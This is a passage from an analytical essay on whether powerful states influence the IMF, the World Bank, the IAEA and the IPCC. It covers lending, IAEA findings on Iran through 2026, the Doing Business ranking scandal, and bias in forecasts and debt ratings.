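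Milei was a close ally of Trump, so Stone's theory would predict the large first payment and early waiver, but the Fund might have offered the same terms to any large debtor whose reforms it wanted to succeed. Better evidence of American motives came in October 2025, when the US Treasury gave Argentina a $20 billion currency swap line, which let it exchange pesos for dollars. Trump said he would not be generous if Milei lost that month's congressional elections. But this was American money, which the United States could offer without the IMF. Copelovitch and Powers argue that scholars overlook such direct rescues, and that other IMF members often worry that Washington has not done enough on its own before the Fund steps in.

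Ukraine's loan drew much wider support. In March 2023 the IMF approved $15.6 billion over four years, shortly after changing its rules to allow full programmes for countries facing exceptional uncertainty. No one knew when the war would end or how much of its tax base Ukraine would keep. The economic case for the loan was that the government had been printing money to pay for the war, and that a programme would help coordinate a much larger package of foreign aid. Inflation fell from 27 percent at the end of 2022 to 5 percent a year later.

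The new lending rule applies to any member in a similar position, and nearly all the large shareholders wanted the loan, although changing the rule just before a politically important borrower needed it looks like special treatment. The Fund also kept lending to Ukraine in 2025 while relations between Kyiv and the Trump administration were strained, and in November its staff agreed the outline of another programme of about $8 billion. This evidence supports Copelovitch's view better than the theory that Washington alone controls the Fund.

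### Lending at the World Bank

The World Bank evidence also covers terms, not only amounts. Christopher Kilby (2009), in *The Political Economy of Conditionality*, studied payments under loans that the Bank had made in return for economic reforms. For most borrowers, payments depended partly on how well the government managed its economy, but this link was weaker for countries aligned with the United States. This resembles Stone's finding from Africa, where friendly governments were also penalized less for poor performance.

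In *Pleasing the Principal* (2021), Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan found that borrowers that voted with the United States in the General Assembly had to carry out fewer reforms, in fewer and less demanding areas. They found no sign that borrowers had asked for American help or that Washington had intervened for them. They concluded that the staff, perhaps without noticing, designed programmes that would suit American preferences.

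The idea that staff anticipate American wishes is less certain than the favouritism itself, because it rests partly on a lack of evidence for direct pressure, and private requests rarely leave a record. But it is plausible, since staff who want a project to go smoothly have good reason to avoid one that a large shareholder will dislike. In Stone's account of the IMF, by contrast, borrowers call on Washington for help. If staff do anticipate American wishes, a rule that forbids governments to instruct them would do little to stop the favouritism.

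Less powerful members benefit too. Developing countries share most of their World Bank directors, and the right to fill the post often rotates within the group. *Corporate Governance at the World Bank and the Dilemma of Global Governance* (2010), by Ashwin Kaja and Eric Werker, uses this rotation to estimate the effect of holding the post, much as other studies use seats on the Security Council. While a developing country's own official was director, its loans from the Bank's main lending arm roughly doubled, an increase of about $60 million on average. The study found no reliable effect on loans from the arm that lends to the poorest countries.

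A single developing country has too few votes to explain the extra money, so Kaja and Werker pointed to informal influence, such as good relations among directors and staff. This would not require any US involvement. The extra money still looks like favouritism, because a country does not become needier when its official joins the board. Morrison found that the effect declined after reforms that the leading donors had promoted, so weak members can also influence an organization, but strong members sometimes limit that influence.

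### Choosing the two heads

The head of each organization decides which loans reach its board, so the custom that a European leads the IMF and an American leads the World Bank could matter as much as any vote. In practice the United States has a say over both jobs. In 2000 the Clinton administration rejected Caio Koch-Weser, the European Union's candidate to lead the IMF, and Germany had to propose Horst Köhler instead. The World Bank had its first real contest in 2012, when Jim Yong Kim, the American nominee, defeated Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala of Nigeria. But Ajay Banga was the only nominee for the Bank in 2023, and Kristalina Georgieva was the only one for her second term at the Fund in 2024.

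By custom, an American also holds the Fund's second-highest post, First Deputy Managing Director, and helps decide what the staff propose. In October 2025 the job went to Dan Katz, previously chief of staff to the US Treasury Secretary. Like the rest of the staff, he owes his duty to the Fund, but he came directly from the department that manages American policy toward it.

Researchers have not been able to measure how these appointments affect lending. The usual method compares periods with and without the suspected influence, but apart from interim heads, the World Bank has never had a non-American president. Favours from the head's office would also look much like the behaviour Clark and Dolan describe, in which staff anticipate American wishes. The custom is therefore a plausible cause of the favouritism found in the lending studies, but those studies cannot show how much of it comes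 from the choice of leaders.

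## Did power or evidence decide the IAEA's handling of Iran?

The United States has more votes than any other member at the IMF and the World Bank, and a veto on the Security Council. On the IAEA's Board of Governors it has one vote out of 35, so if it has swayed the board's decisions, it must have done so through informal influence. The best-documented case for testing this is the long dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. The board has found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement twice, in 2005 and 2025, both times with American support.

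### One vote each

Under the IAEA Statute, most board decisions need a majority of the members "present and voting". Abstentions do not count, so a resolution can pass with fewer than 18 votes. Each of the 35 members has an equal share of the power on the Banzhaf index, about 2.9 percent.

Board members have equal votes but unequal access to seats. The board designates the most advanced nuclear countries afresh every year, so they can stay on indefinitely, while an elected member cannot immediately win the same kind of seat again. The Statute also divides most of the elected seats by region, with five for Latin America, four each for Western Europe and Africa, three for Eastern Europe and only four for the whole of Asia and the Pacific. In September 2005, NATO and European Union countries, together with Japan, South Korea and Australia, held 16 of the 35 seats, two short of a majority of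 the full board.

A member that owes two years of contributions normally loses its vote throughout the IAEA, including on the board, which is a stricter rule than the Security Council's. One member lost its vote this way in June 2026, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

The Statute also sets out what should follow a breach. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the board. If the board agrees that a state has broken its agreement, it must call on the state to correct the breach and "shall report" it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The board can cut off the agency's technical help, but only the Council can impose sanctions.

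In practice the board has much more freedom than this suggests. Governments have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, points out in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that the Statute also sets no deadline for the report to the Council.

The standard safeguards agreement gives the board more discretion still. Countries without nuclear weapons sign it under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which they promise not to acquire them. The board may report a state if inspectors cannot confirm that it has diverted no nuclear material to weapons, even without proof that it has. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) explains that the negotiators chose this standard because they doubted that inspectors would find conclusive proof. But the board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure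 it, and a government that wants to delay a report can keep asking for more opportunities.

### The Iran file, 2002–2006

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Natanz was a plant for enriching uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, but highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb.

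Inspectors spent much of 2003 in Iran. On 10 November, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei reported that Iran had concealed many of its nuclear activities and had breached its safeguards agreement. Iran had used 1.6 kilograms of uranium gas to test centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It had also used about 800 kilograms of other uranium compounds and 30 kilograms of uranium metal in undeclared experiments, according to Goldschmidt.

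ElBaradei did not use the word "non-compliance" to describe Iran's conduct. The Bush administration wanted him to, because it believed the word would oblige the board to refer the case to the UN Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and preferred to wait. According to Findlay (2016), *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, ElBaradei asked the agency's lawyers, who concluded that he could choose his own terms and that "breach" meant the same as "non-compliance".

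Three weeks before the report, the foreign ministers of the three European countries went to Tehran. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. In return, the ministers indicated that the board should be able to settle the matter itself. Goldschmidt cites this bargain as the main reason the board did not report Iran to the Council that November. The board deplored Iran's concealment and breaches but made no formal finding.

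The arrangement lasted, with interruptions, until August 2005, when Iran restarted a plant at Isfahan that turns uranium ore into feedstock for centrifuges. The European governments then joined the American campaign to refer Iran to the Council. On 24 September the board found, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), that Iran's breaches "constitute non compliance". It based the finding on breaches detailed in ElBaradei's report of November 2003, so it had known of them for more than 22 months.

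Iran had changed its behaviour over the suspension, which was voluntary. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, argued at the time that restarting Isfahan could not count as non-compliance, and that ElBaradei's latest report had noted progress. Traces of highly enriched uranium on Iranian centrifuges, once a major worry, now seemed to have come with imported parts, as Iran had claimed.

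The magazine was right about the trigger, but its challenge to the legal basis was weaker. The November 2003 report described serious breaches, and later corrections did not undo them. The board found Libya in non-compliance less than three weeks after receiving a report with nearly the same wording. The evidence was enough for a finding against Iran in 2003, but negotiations determined when the board would make one. Politics delayed the finding for two years, which worked in Iran's favour and went against the wishes of the United States.

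The sponsors had to make concessions in September 2005 too. They dropped their initial proposal for an immediate referral because it was too controversial. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* reports that the Europeans also gave up a deadline for ElBaradei's next report because they feared losing votes. The board put off deciding when and how to inform the Council, although the Statute requires a report once the board has made a finding.

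In January 2006 Iran removed the agency's seals from its enrichment equipment and resumed centrifuge work. On 30 January Russia and China agreed to support reporting Iran to the Security Council, on condition that the Council take no action until after the board's March meeting, according to Kerr in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*. The board voted to report Iran on 4 February.

Russia and China had only two votes on the IAEA Board, and the sponsors could have won without them. The sponsors courted them because either could veto any action the Security Council tried to take next. Their vetoes in the Council therefore gave them influence over the Board, where no country has a veto.

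### Which governments changed their votes?

The board votes behind closed doors, but diplomats leak the results. Iran Watch's *Vote Tally for Resolution on the Implementation of Safeguards* (2005) lists 22 votes for the finding, one against and 12 abstentions. Iran Watch's 2006 tally of the same title lists 27 votes for the report to the Council, three against and five abstentions. Ten of the 35 members had changed between the two votes, so the five-vote rise in support does not on its own show how many governments changed their minds.

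| | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The 25 members present for both votes** | | | |
| September 2005 | 17 | 1 | 7 |
| February 2006 | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| **The members that changed** | | | |
| Ten that left, September 2005 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ten that replaced them, February 2006 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Support increased only because Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen moved from abstaining to voting in favour. No government moved the other way. The change in membership did not change the number in favour but added two votes against, from Cuba and Syria. Iran had expected the new members to be more sympathetic, and overall they were slightly more so.

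Because the two resolutions asked for different things, a government could change its vote without changing its opinion. One that had not wanted a legal finding in September could still accept that the Council should hear about Iran, particularly after Iran had broken the seals. The agreement with Russia and China may also have swayed other governments. Once those two had decided to vote yes, a small country had less reason to risk annoying Washington by abstaining.

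The strongest evidence of pressure concerns India, which voted yes both times. In July 2005 President Bush had promised India civilian nuclear trade, but Congress had to change US law first. India had long been largely excluded from this trade because it had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. Observers called India's September vote a surprise, and Lewis (2005), in *IAEA BoG Refers Iran … Kinda*, found it notable mainly because the United States had put so much pressure on India.

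Kerr's *IAEA Unlikely to Refer Iran to Security Council* reports that India issued a statement disputing the finding of non-compliance on the same day it voted for it. A government persuaded by the inspectors' evidence would have had no reason to dispute the finding. In January 2006, before the second vote, the American ambassador in New Delhi, David Mulford, said publicly that the nuclear agreement would probably die in Congress if India did not oppose Iran. Stephen Rademaker, a former senior State Department official, said in 2007 that the United States had coerced both votes.

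India may also have had its own reasons to oppose another nuclear-armed state in its region. But its statement and the two Americans' remarks are better evidence than there is in most cases of alleged vote buying. The reward was also much larger than the aid elected members of the Security Council usually receive.

Yet India's vote did not decide either result. Without it, the September resolution would have passed by 21 to 1. Even if all 12 abstainers had voted against it, the resolution would have passed by 22 to 13, and five supporters would also have had to switch to defeat it. As with the Security Council, Washington was probably offering inducements to gain legitimacy. Iran presented the dispute as an attempt by rich countries to deny nuclear technology to poor ones, and India was a leading member of the Non-Aligned Movement, the main diplomatic group of developing countries. An American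 official called it "significant" that every non-aligned member of the board except Venezuela had supported the resolution or abstained.

Other American efforts to win votes were ordinary diplomacy. In September 2005, for instance, the US ambassador to the agency responded to Iran's argument by publicly stressing American support for peaceful nuclear energy. No comparable evidence of threats or rewards has come out for Ghana, Ecuador or the other developing countries that voted yes, though such evidence would be hard to find.

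### Would a friend have been treated the same way?

Pressure on India does not show that the finding against Iran was wrong. Four other cases from those years allow a rough comparison of how the board treated friends and opponents of the United States.

| Country | What it failed to declare | What the board did |
|---|---|---|
| Libya | A nuclear weapons programme, which it admitted in December 2003 | Found non-compliance in March 2004 and told the Council "for information purposes only" |
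| South Korea | Small-scale enrichment and plutonium experiments | Expressed "serious concern" in November 2004 but made no finding |
| Egypt | Uranium, thorium, laboratories and irradiation experiments | Discussed the case in 2005 but made no finding |
| Iran | Uranium, its processing and the sites involved | Found non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it in February 2006 |
| Syria | A suspected reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 | Found non-compliance and reported it in June 2011 |

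The three countries with a history of hostility to the United States received findings, while its two friends did not. The two friends had also committed the mildest breaches, so it is hard to tell from this comparison whether favouritism or sound judgement explains the difference.

In South Korea, scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium with lasers and separated a little plutonium. The government said it discovered the work only while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. It reported the experiments itself and gave inspectors access. Carlson argues that a failure to declare nuclear material is not automatically non-compliance. He says the board has to ask whether the failure could be part of a route to a weapon, and the state has to show that it was not. He attributes the South Korean and Egyptian failures to poor training and weak regulators.

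Goldschmidt thinks both were clear cases of non-compliance. He notes that some of South Korea's early actions looked like attempts at concealment, and thinks politics played a dominant part in sparing South Korea. At the time, the board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose breaches were much worse, and South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme.

The board's handling of Egypt is harder to defend than its handling of South Korea. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of one uranium compound and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 percent. The board apparently considered it mitigating that some of the work was old and that Egyptian scientists had published parts of it. But the irradiation experiments ran from 1990 to 2003, and Goldschmidt objects that publishing an experiment does not replace declaring it. He suspects that the board did not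 want to put Egypt in the same category as Iran.

Even Goldschmidt accepts that Iran's case was very different. Inspectors found no military involvement or policy of concealment in South Korea or Egypt, whereas Iran had hidden a programme that could plausibly have had a military purpose. A neutral board could therefore have treated Iran more severely, but it is harder to see why it would have made no finding at all in the other two cases, because a finding need not have led to punishment. The board had already reported Romania and Libya to the Security Council for information only, and the Council took no action against either. After the finding against it, Libya regained diplomatic relations with Washington and took a Council seat in 2008.

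South Korea, then a board member, voted for the finding against Iran in September 2005, ten months after the board had declined to make such a finding against South Korea. Egypt joined the board that autumn and voted in February 2006 to report Iran. Neither vote was improper, but they help to explain why some listened to Iran's complaint of double standards.

Syria's case shows that the board did not always act quickly against states hostile to the United States. Syria cleared and levelled the bombed site, then refused inspectors access to other places they wanted to see. Goldschmidt wanted the board to demand access in November 2008 and to order a special inspection if Syria refused. The board waited until June 2011, when it voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action.

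Findlay sees a steady fall in support for such findings and considers it evidence that the board has become more political, mainly because of a split between Western and non-aligned members. He adds that the cases have become more technical and ambiguous, and that accused states have begun to support each other. But support for resolutions against Iran grew again in 2026.

Goldschmidt proposes taking away some of the board's discretion. Any special report on a single country would count as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General stated otherwise, and the board would correct the South Korean and Egyptian cases by making findings for information only. One objection is that inspectors would then mention awkward cases only in the agency's confidential annual report. Goldschmidt thinks the risk is low, because the staff would not want to be caught hiding a weapons programme. Findlay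 (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, argues against any automatic rule, because he thinks marginal cases will always need judgement and the board should take responsibility for it. Goldschmidt's rule would make favouritism more visible, since a government that wanted to spare a friend would need an explicit exception. But it would also move the pressure from the board to the Director General.

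### From the 2015 deal to the 2026 referral

After the 2006 report, the Security Council legally required Iran to suspend enrichment, which Iran had done voluntarily in 2003, and then imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, Russia and China, to limit its programme in return for sanctions relief.

The 2015 deal required the agency to make a final assessment of whether Iran had once worked on nuclear weapons. Findlay recounts that the assessment, published that December, recorded gaps in Iran's cooperation and called some of its explanations implausible. Two weeks later the board closed its consideration of the issue anyway, as Iran had long demanded. All the major powers wanted the deal to go ahead. As in 2003, when Britain, France and Germany were seeking an agreement, the board did not let unresolved questions about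 Iran's past block a deal.

The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits. From 2019 the agency asked Iran to explain uranium traces that inspectors had found at several undeclared sites, but never received a technically credible answer. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance for a second time, by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in during the 12-day war.

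The IAEA board made this second finding on 12 June 2025, over Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate on undeclared material. The board recalled the finding and its date in its June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, carrying a Reuters report, gives the same date. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead places the finding in June 2026 and treats it as a response to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites.

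The board made its 2025 finding before the bombing and based it on questions that Iran had failed to answer for years. A finding made afterward would have condemned Iran for a problem that its accusers had helped to create. The timing still served Israel and the United States, whatever the board intended.

Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. The old UN sanctions returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the Security Council resolution endorsing the 2015 deal. Under that clause, sanctions came back unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not stop this with a veto, because vetoing that resolution would also have brought the sanctions back.

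Inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since June 2025. The IAEA estimated that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. If enriched further, that uranium could be enough for about ten bombs. The agency cannot tell where it is or how much remains. Iran says its programme is peaceful.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. On 10 June the board voted by 21 to 3, with ten abstentions, to demand information and access, and on 9 September it voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against both times. The board's membership was the same for both votes, so the two extra votes came from governments that had abstained in June. As in 2005, the board was slow to make the report that the Statute requires, this time taking 15 months.

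Iran's representative, Reza Najafi, said that the board had acted under political pressure from the United States and its allies and that the resolution had no basis (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran also argues that the attacks have made inspections impossible. In the week of the vote, American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan (Jamaica Gleaner, *World News September 10 2026*, 2026). The United States was thus still at war with Iran when it sponsored a resolution about access to sites it had bombed. Russia and China said in a joint statement with Iran that the referral lacked a legal basis and risked politicizing a technical matter.

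Others besides Iran's allies have made similar complaints. *2015 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2016), a post on the international law blog Arms Control Law, accused the agency of singling Iran out for discriminatory compliance standards.

The four Western sponsors reply that the duty to accept inspections does not depend on politics. The American ambassador to the agency, Wells Griffith, said for all four that "safeguards obligations are not optional". The UK government (2025) had earlier published a joint statement, which said that Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy depends on its full compliance with the NPT. The four also warned in June 2026 that Iran's conduct threatened the integrity of the whole inspection system, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. If a country could end inspections whenever it came under attack, inspectors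 would lose access just when governments most needed to know what had happened to the uranium.

Iran's safety argument has some legal support, but not enough to excuse a complete refusal. Carlson explains that the standard agreement lets a state temporarily keep inspectors away from a dangerous site if it promptly arranges another way for the agency to do its work. By 2022 no state had used this provision. Iran has admitted inspectors to some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power station, but has given no updated account of its enriched uranium. Its president told Fox News in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that safety is not the only obstacle.

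The charge that the referral has no legal basis is weak. The Statute requires a report after a finding, and Russia and China voted for one in 2006, when the board's finding was also months old. The difference now is their relationship with Iran and the West. Their objection that the process is political is stronger, because politics has influenced the timing of the board's actions in every phase of the dispute. Although the votes hurt Iran, it also benefited from the delays.

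The 2006 report led to sanctions because Russia and China supported it. Both can veto any new measure, and in the month of the referral they vetoed the American draft to extend UN monitoring of the existing sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organization, called the referral "an exercise in futility".

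## Do powerful members change what the organizations publish?

Besides making loans, the IMF and the World Bank publish forecasts, rankings and risk ratings, and their publishing most resembles what a shared AI advisor would do. A member that can change a published number, usually without a vote, influences everyone who relies on it. In the best-documented case, managers at the World Bank altered a ranking in favour of China and, two years later, of Saudi Arabia.

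### The Doing Business rankings

*Doing Business* was a yearly World Bank report that scored and ranked countries on how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. In January 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how improper changes had got into two editions. The firm's lawyers reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

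China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition. From May 2017 its officials complained that the ranking ignored their reforms, but the draft of the next edition put China 85th, because countries with similar scores had improved more. The Bank was then negotiating a capital increase, in which members would pay in more money and the Bank would recalculate their ownership shares. China was expected to play a key part. President Jim Yong Kim and his chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, who now heads the IMF, were leading the campaign for the increase.

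Kim's aides first asked the ranking team to count Hong Kong's data as part of China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Georgieva ruled this out for political reasons. The team then considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of their average, but the same change would have helped other countries too. At that point the senior director for research suggested publishing the true figures with a long explanation of China's progress.

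Instead, a small group looked for figures that it could change with a plausible excuse and without affecting other countries. One was the score for a Chinese law on secured loans, on which experts disagreed. Three such changes returned China to 78th, its rank a year earlier. According to the senior director, Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

The changes to the 2020 edition had more varied motives. Simeon Djankov, who had helped found the report and advised Georgieva in 2017, was by then a director in the research department. The draft list of the most improved countries ranked Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second, and Djankov told the team to move Jordan down. When a check showed that Jordan's data were correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead.

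| Edition | Country | What staff changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | Data on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and paying taxes | Rose from 85th to 78th |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | One more point for its treatment of debts, and less time needed to comply with value added tax | Overtook Jordan as most improved |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | A matching change for its similar tax | No change in rank |
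| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Three reforms left out | Lost nearly two points and its place among the most improved |

Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, including on the rules that the report measured, and first place would have made that advice look effective. The World Bank (2020) said in April 2020 that its advisory work was strictly separate from the rankings. But members of the ranking team told the lawyers that colleagues who advised governments had lobbied them to recognize those governments' reforms. Azerbaijan's case involved no powerful member. Djankov distrusted its government and overruled staff who had confirmed most of its reforms.

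Most of those accused denied wrongdoing. Georgieva said she had not asked Djankov to get involved in 2017, and she rejected the findings about her role in a statement quoted in Devex's *The World Bank's Doing Business scandal*. Djankov said he had no part in revising the 2018 edition and had been in London for most of the period, but he had approved the changes by email, and the Bank's door records showed him at its headquarters. Kim said his aides might have mistaken his wish to be informed for an instruction. The lawyers found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes, though one of his top aides said he himself would not have discussed altering the method on his own initiative.

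It is well established that staff changed the data, because the Bank's own review in December 2020 had identified the same three changes for China. It is less certain who ordered the changes, because the lawyers had to choose between conflicting witnesses. The IMF (2021) reported in October that its Executive Board had questioned both the lawyers and Georgieva for a second time. The board then decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly, and kept her as Managing Director.

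The lawyers described pressure from the Bank's own leaders, who needed China's cooperation. They did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct, since many governments lobbied about their rankings. China holds less than 6 percent of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm, so its formal power explains little. The two episodes show senior managers changing published data for members whose money or goodwill they wanted, but because the beneficiaries differed, they do not amount to capture by any one member.

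According to the World Bank (2021), staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020. Management paused the next edition and ordered several reviews. The Bank released the lawyers' findings on 16 September 2021 and ended the report the same day. *World Bank kills business climate report after ethics probe* (2021) quotes the Bank's explanation that the reviews had raised "ethical matters", including the conduct of former board officials.

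### IMF forecasts

The IMF forecasts growth and inflation for most of the world's countries twice a year. Its economists start with a statistical model and then adjust the results using their judgement, based partly on talks with governments. Rich countries and the largest developing ones supply a full set of their own projections. A government facing an election has reason to want an optimistic forecast.

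Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008), in *The political economy of IMF forecasts*, compared the Fund's autumn forecasts for the following year with what actually happened, for up to 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. They defined the error as

error = forecast − actual result

so a negative error for inflation means that the forecast was too optimistic. On average, the Fund did not flatter everyone. It forecast inflation in rich countries 0.24 percentage points too low, which is optimistic, but it also forecast growth in other countries 0.36 points too low, which is pessimistic.

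The political pattern appeared before elections. In the study's more conservative estimates, a full year's run-up to an election changed the inflation error by

5.8 − 11.1 × v

percentage points, where v is the share of votes in the UN General Assembly on which the country sided with the United States (an abstention counts as half). Kenya sided with the United States 21 percent of the time before its 2002 election, so the formula gives a forecast 3.4 points too high. The Fund's real forecast was 3 points too high, in a year when inflation was only 2 percent.

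The formula turns negative only above about 52 percent agreement with the United States, and even Poland and France reached only 54 percent in the election years that the study lists. The estimates are therefore better evidence of harsh forecasts for countries that voted against the United States than of favourable forecasts for countries that voted with it. The study also predicted that France's inflation forecast for 2001 would be 1.8 points too low, mostly because of a general effect of voting with the United States that is not statistically significant on its own. French inflation was 1.8 percent that year, so a bias of that size would have meant forecasting no inflation. The actual forecast was 0.7 points too low.

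Countries that voted with the United States also received more optimistic growth forecasts, but the size of the effect varies widely by method. Voting with the United States half the time instead of a fifth of the time went with a growth forecast 0.7 points higher by one method and 6 points higher by the other. The larger figure is not believable, and the smaller is significant only at the 10 percent level. A seat on the Security Council, which seems to help countries get loans, had no reliable effect on either forecast in the main tests.

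Large borrowers from the Fund received lower inflation forecasts as well. An extra 1 percent of the Fund's outstanding credit lowered a country's forecast by about a third of a point. Dreher and colleagues call this "defensive forecasting", because a gloomy forecast would suggest that the Fund's own loan was failing. The result is statistically significant by only one of their two methods, and it concerns the staff's interests more than any member's. In 2014 the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office found that forecasts in most lending programmes were unbiased, but that those for the largest and most prominent loans were too optimistic at first.

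### Debt ratings

The IMF and the World Bank also rate the risk that a poor country will fail to pay its debts. Staff from both first classify a country's capacity to carry debt as weak, medium or strong. They then forecast its debt and compare it with a fixed limit of 30 percent of national income for weak countries and 55 percent for strong ones. A country is at low risk if it stays under its limit even in pessimistic scenarios, at moderate risk if it exceeds the limit only in those scenarios, and at high risk if it exceeds the limit in the main forecast. A fourth rating covers countries already in distress. Staff can depart from the result if they think special circumstances justify it.

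The World Bank uses these ratings when deciding how to divide its help to poor countries between grants and loans. Other development banks follow similar rules, and a high-risk rating raises a government's cost of borrowing from private investors.

Because the limits are mechanical, researchers can calculate the rating that the rules imply and compare it with the one that staff gave. *Room for discretion?* (Lang and Presbitero 2018) makes this comparison for 377 assessments from December 2006 to January 2015. Countries aligned with the major shareholders were more likely to receive a better rating than the rules implied, especially in election years. This design is stronger than comparing aligned countries with others, because the mechanical rating already reflects each country's economic position. Staff may still know something that the model leaves out, but it would be odd if that information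 favoured aligned countries more often in election years.

*The Geopolitics of Debt Sustainability Analysis* (Cheng, Rosendorff and Shim, 2025) examines 1,013 debt sustainability assessments of 78 countries from 2005 to 2024. After allowing for debt, growth, reserves and other economic conditions, countries that received twice as much American aid had an estimated 15 percent lower odds of a worse rating, while those that received twice as much Chinese aid had about 4 percent higher odds. Countries that voted more like the United States in the UN also had more favourable wording in the summaries of their assessments.

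These results are preliminary, and the apparent penalty for closeness to China is the least secure. Economists could have good reason to worry about hidden debts and the terms of Chinese loans. The study also used UN votes to measure distance from China and from the United States in separate tests. A country that votes unlike one tends to vote like the other, so the two tests partly repeat each other. The ratings analysis compares countries within a region instead of each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries could explain some of the result.

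Cheng and colleagues tried to answer this question using the IMF's 2010 reform, which gave China a larger share of the votes. They found that bias in debt forecasts appeared to shrink after 2010. But most of the estimated changes are not significant even at the 10 percent level. The new shares also took effect only in 2016, so they cannot easily explain a change that began in 2010.

Staff can also influence a rating by adjusting the projections that determine a country's class. Finance for Development Lab's *Lifting the hood of the LIC-DSF to revamp its accuracy and transparency* reports sharp breaks in the data around the thresholds and treats them as evidence of some manipulation. The breaks do not show who benefits, and an economist may adjust projections only to spare a poor country an abrupt downgrade.

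The two institutions were revising the framework in 2026. IISD (2026), a research institute, welcomed new indicators for domestic debt but warned that a more sophisticated framework is not necessarily clearer. Added complexity would also give staff more room for judgement and make ratings harder for outsiders to recalculate.

### Candor toward the largest members

The United States and the other leading shareholders rarely borrow from the Fund, so the risk is that staff will hold back criticism of their policies. In 2011 the Independent Evaluation Office examined why the Fund had failed to warn of the financial crisis that began in 2007. It found that the Fund had praised American and British financial regulation and recommended it to other countries. It attributed the failure to groupthink and a widespread belief that markets would correct themselves.

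Many staff told the evaluators that there were limits to how critical they could be of the largest shareholders, and some did not expect their managers to support them if they tried. The evaluators concluded that staff had censored themselves even without open pressure. These accounts may be partly self-serving, because economists who missed a crisis have a reason to blame their employer's politics. Many private forecasters who did not answer to those shareholders missed it too.

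The United States had not agreed to a detailed IMF review of its financial system before the 2008 financial crisis, when such reviews were voluntary. In 2010 the IMF made them compulsory for 25 countries with important financial sectors. The rule stopped large members from refusing a review, but it could not make the reviewers more willing to criticize them.

### When governments approve the text openly

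The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the UN's members, gives governments a formal say over what it publishes. Scientists write long chapters, revise them after comments from experts and governments, and draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, by consensus, with the lead authors in the room. The authors can reject wording that the chapters do not support. Governments accept the chapters as a whole without rewriting them.

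In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summary of its report on cutting emissions. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed where emissions were growing fastest. Some governments feared that these groupings would affect how climate negotiators divided obligations, and delegates removed the figures. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international agreements, complained that governments had cut about three-quarters of the text in the summary's section on that topic.

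Anyone could still find the deleted figures in the longer report, but they were less prominent there, since most officials and journalists read only the summary and would not know what was missing. Consensus also gives every government something close to a veto on each sentence, so a small country can weaken the text as effectively as a large one. But consensus makes the findings harder for governments to dismiss, because their own delegates approved them.

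The World Bank's research director had proposed a similar division in 2017, suggesting that the Bank keep China's true rank and add a favourable explanation. China could have disputed the explanation, but readers would still have had the correct rank.

The IPCC process protects readers better against false statements than against omissions. It works partly because the chapters summarize published research that other scientists can check. If the only evidence were a secret dataset, governments could remove an inconvenient finding and readers would have nothing to compare the summary with.

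### How outsiders found the changes

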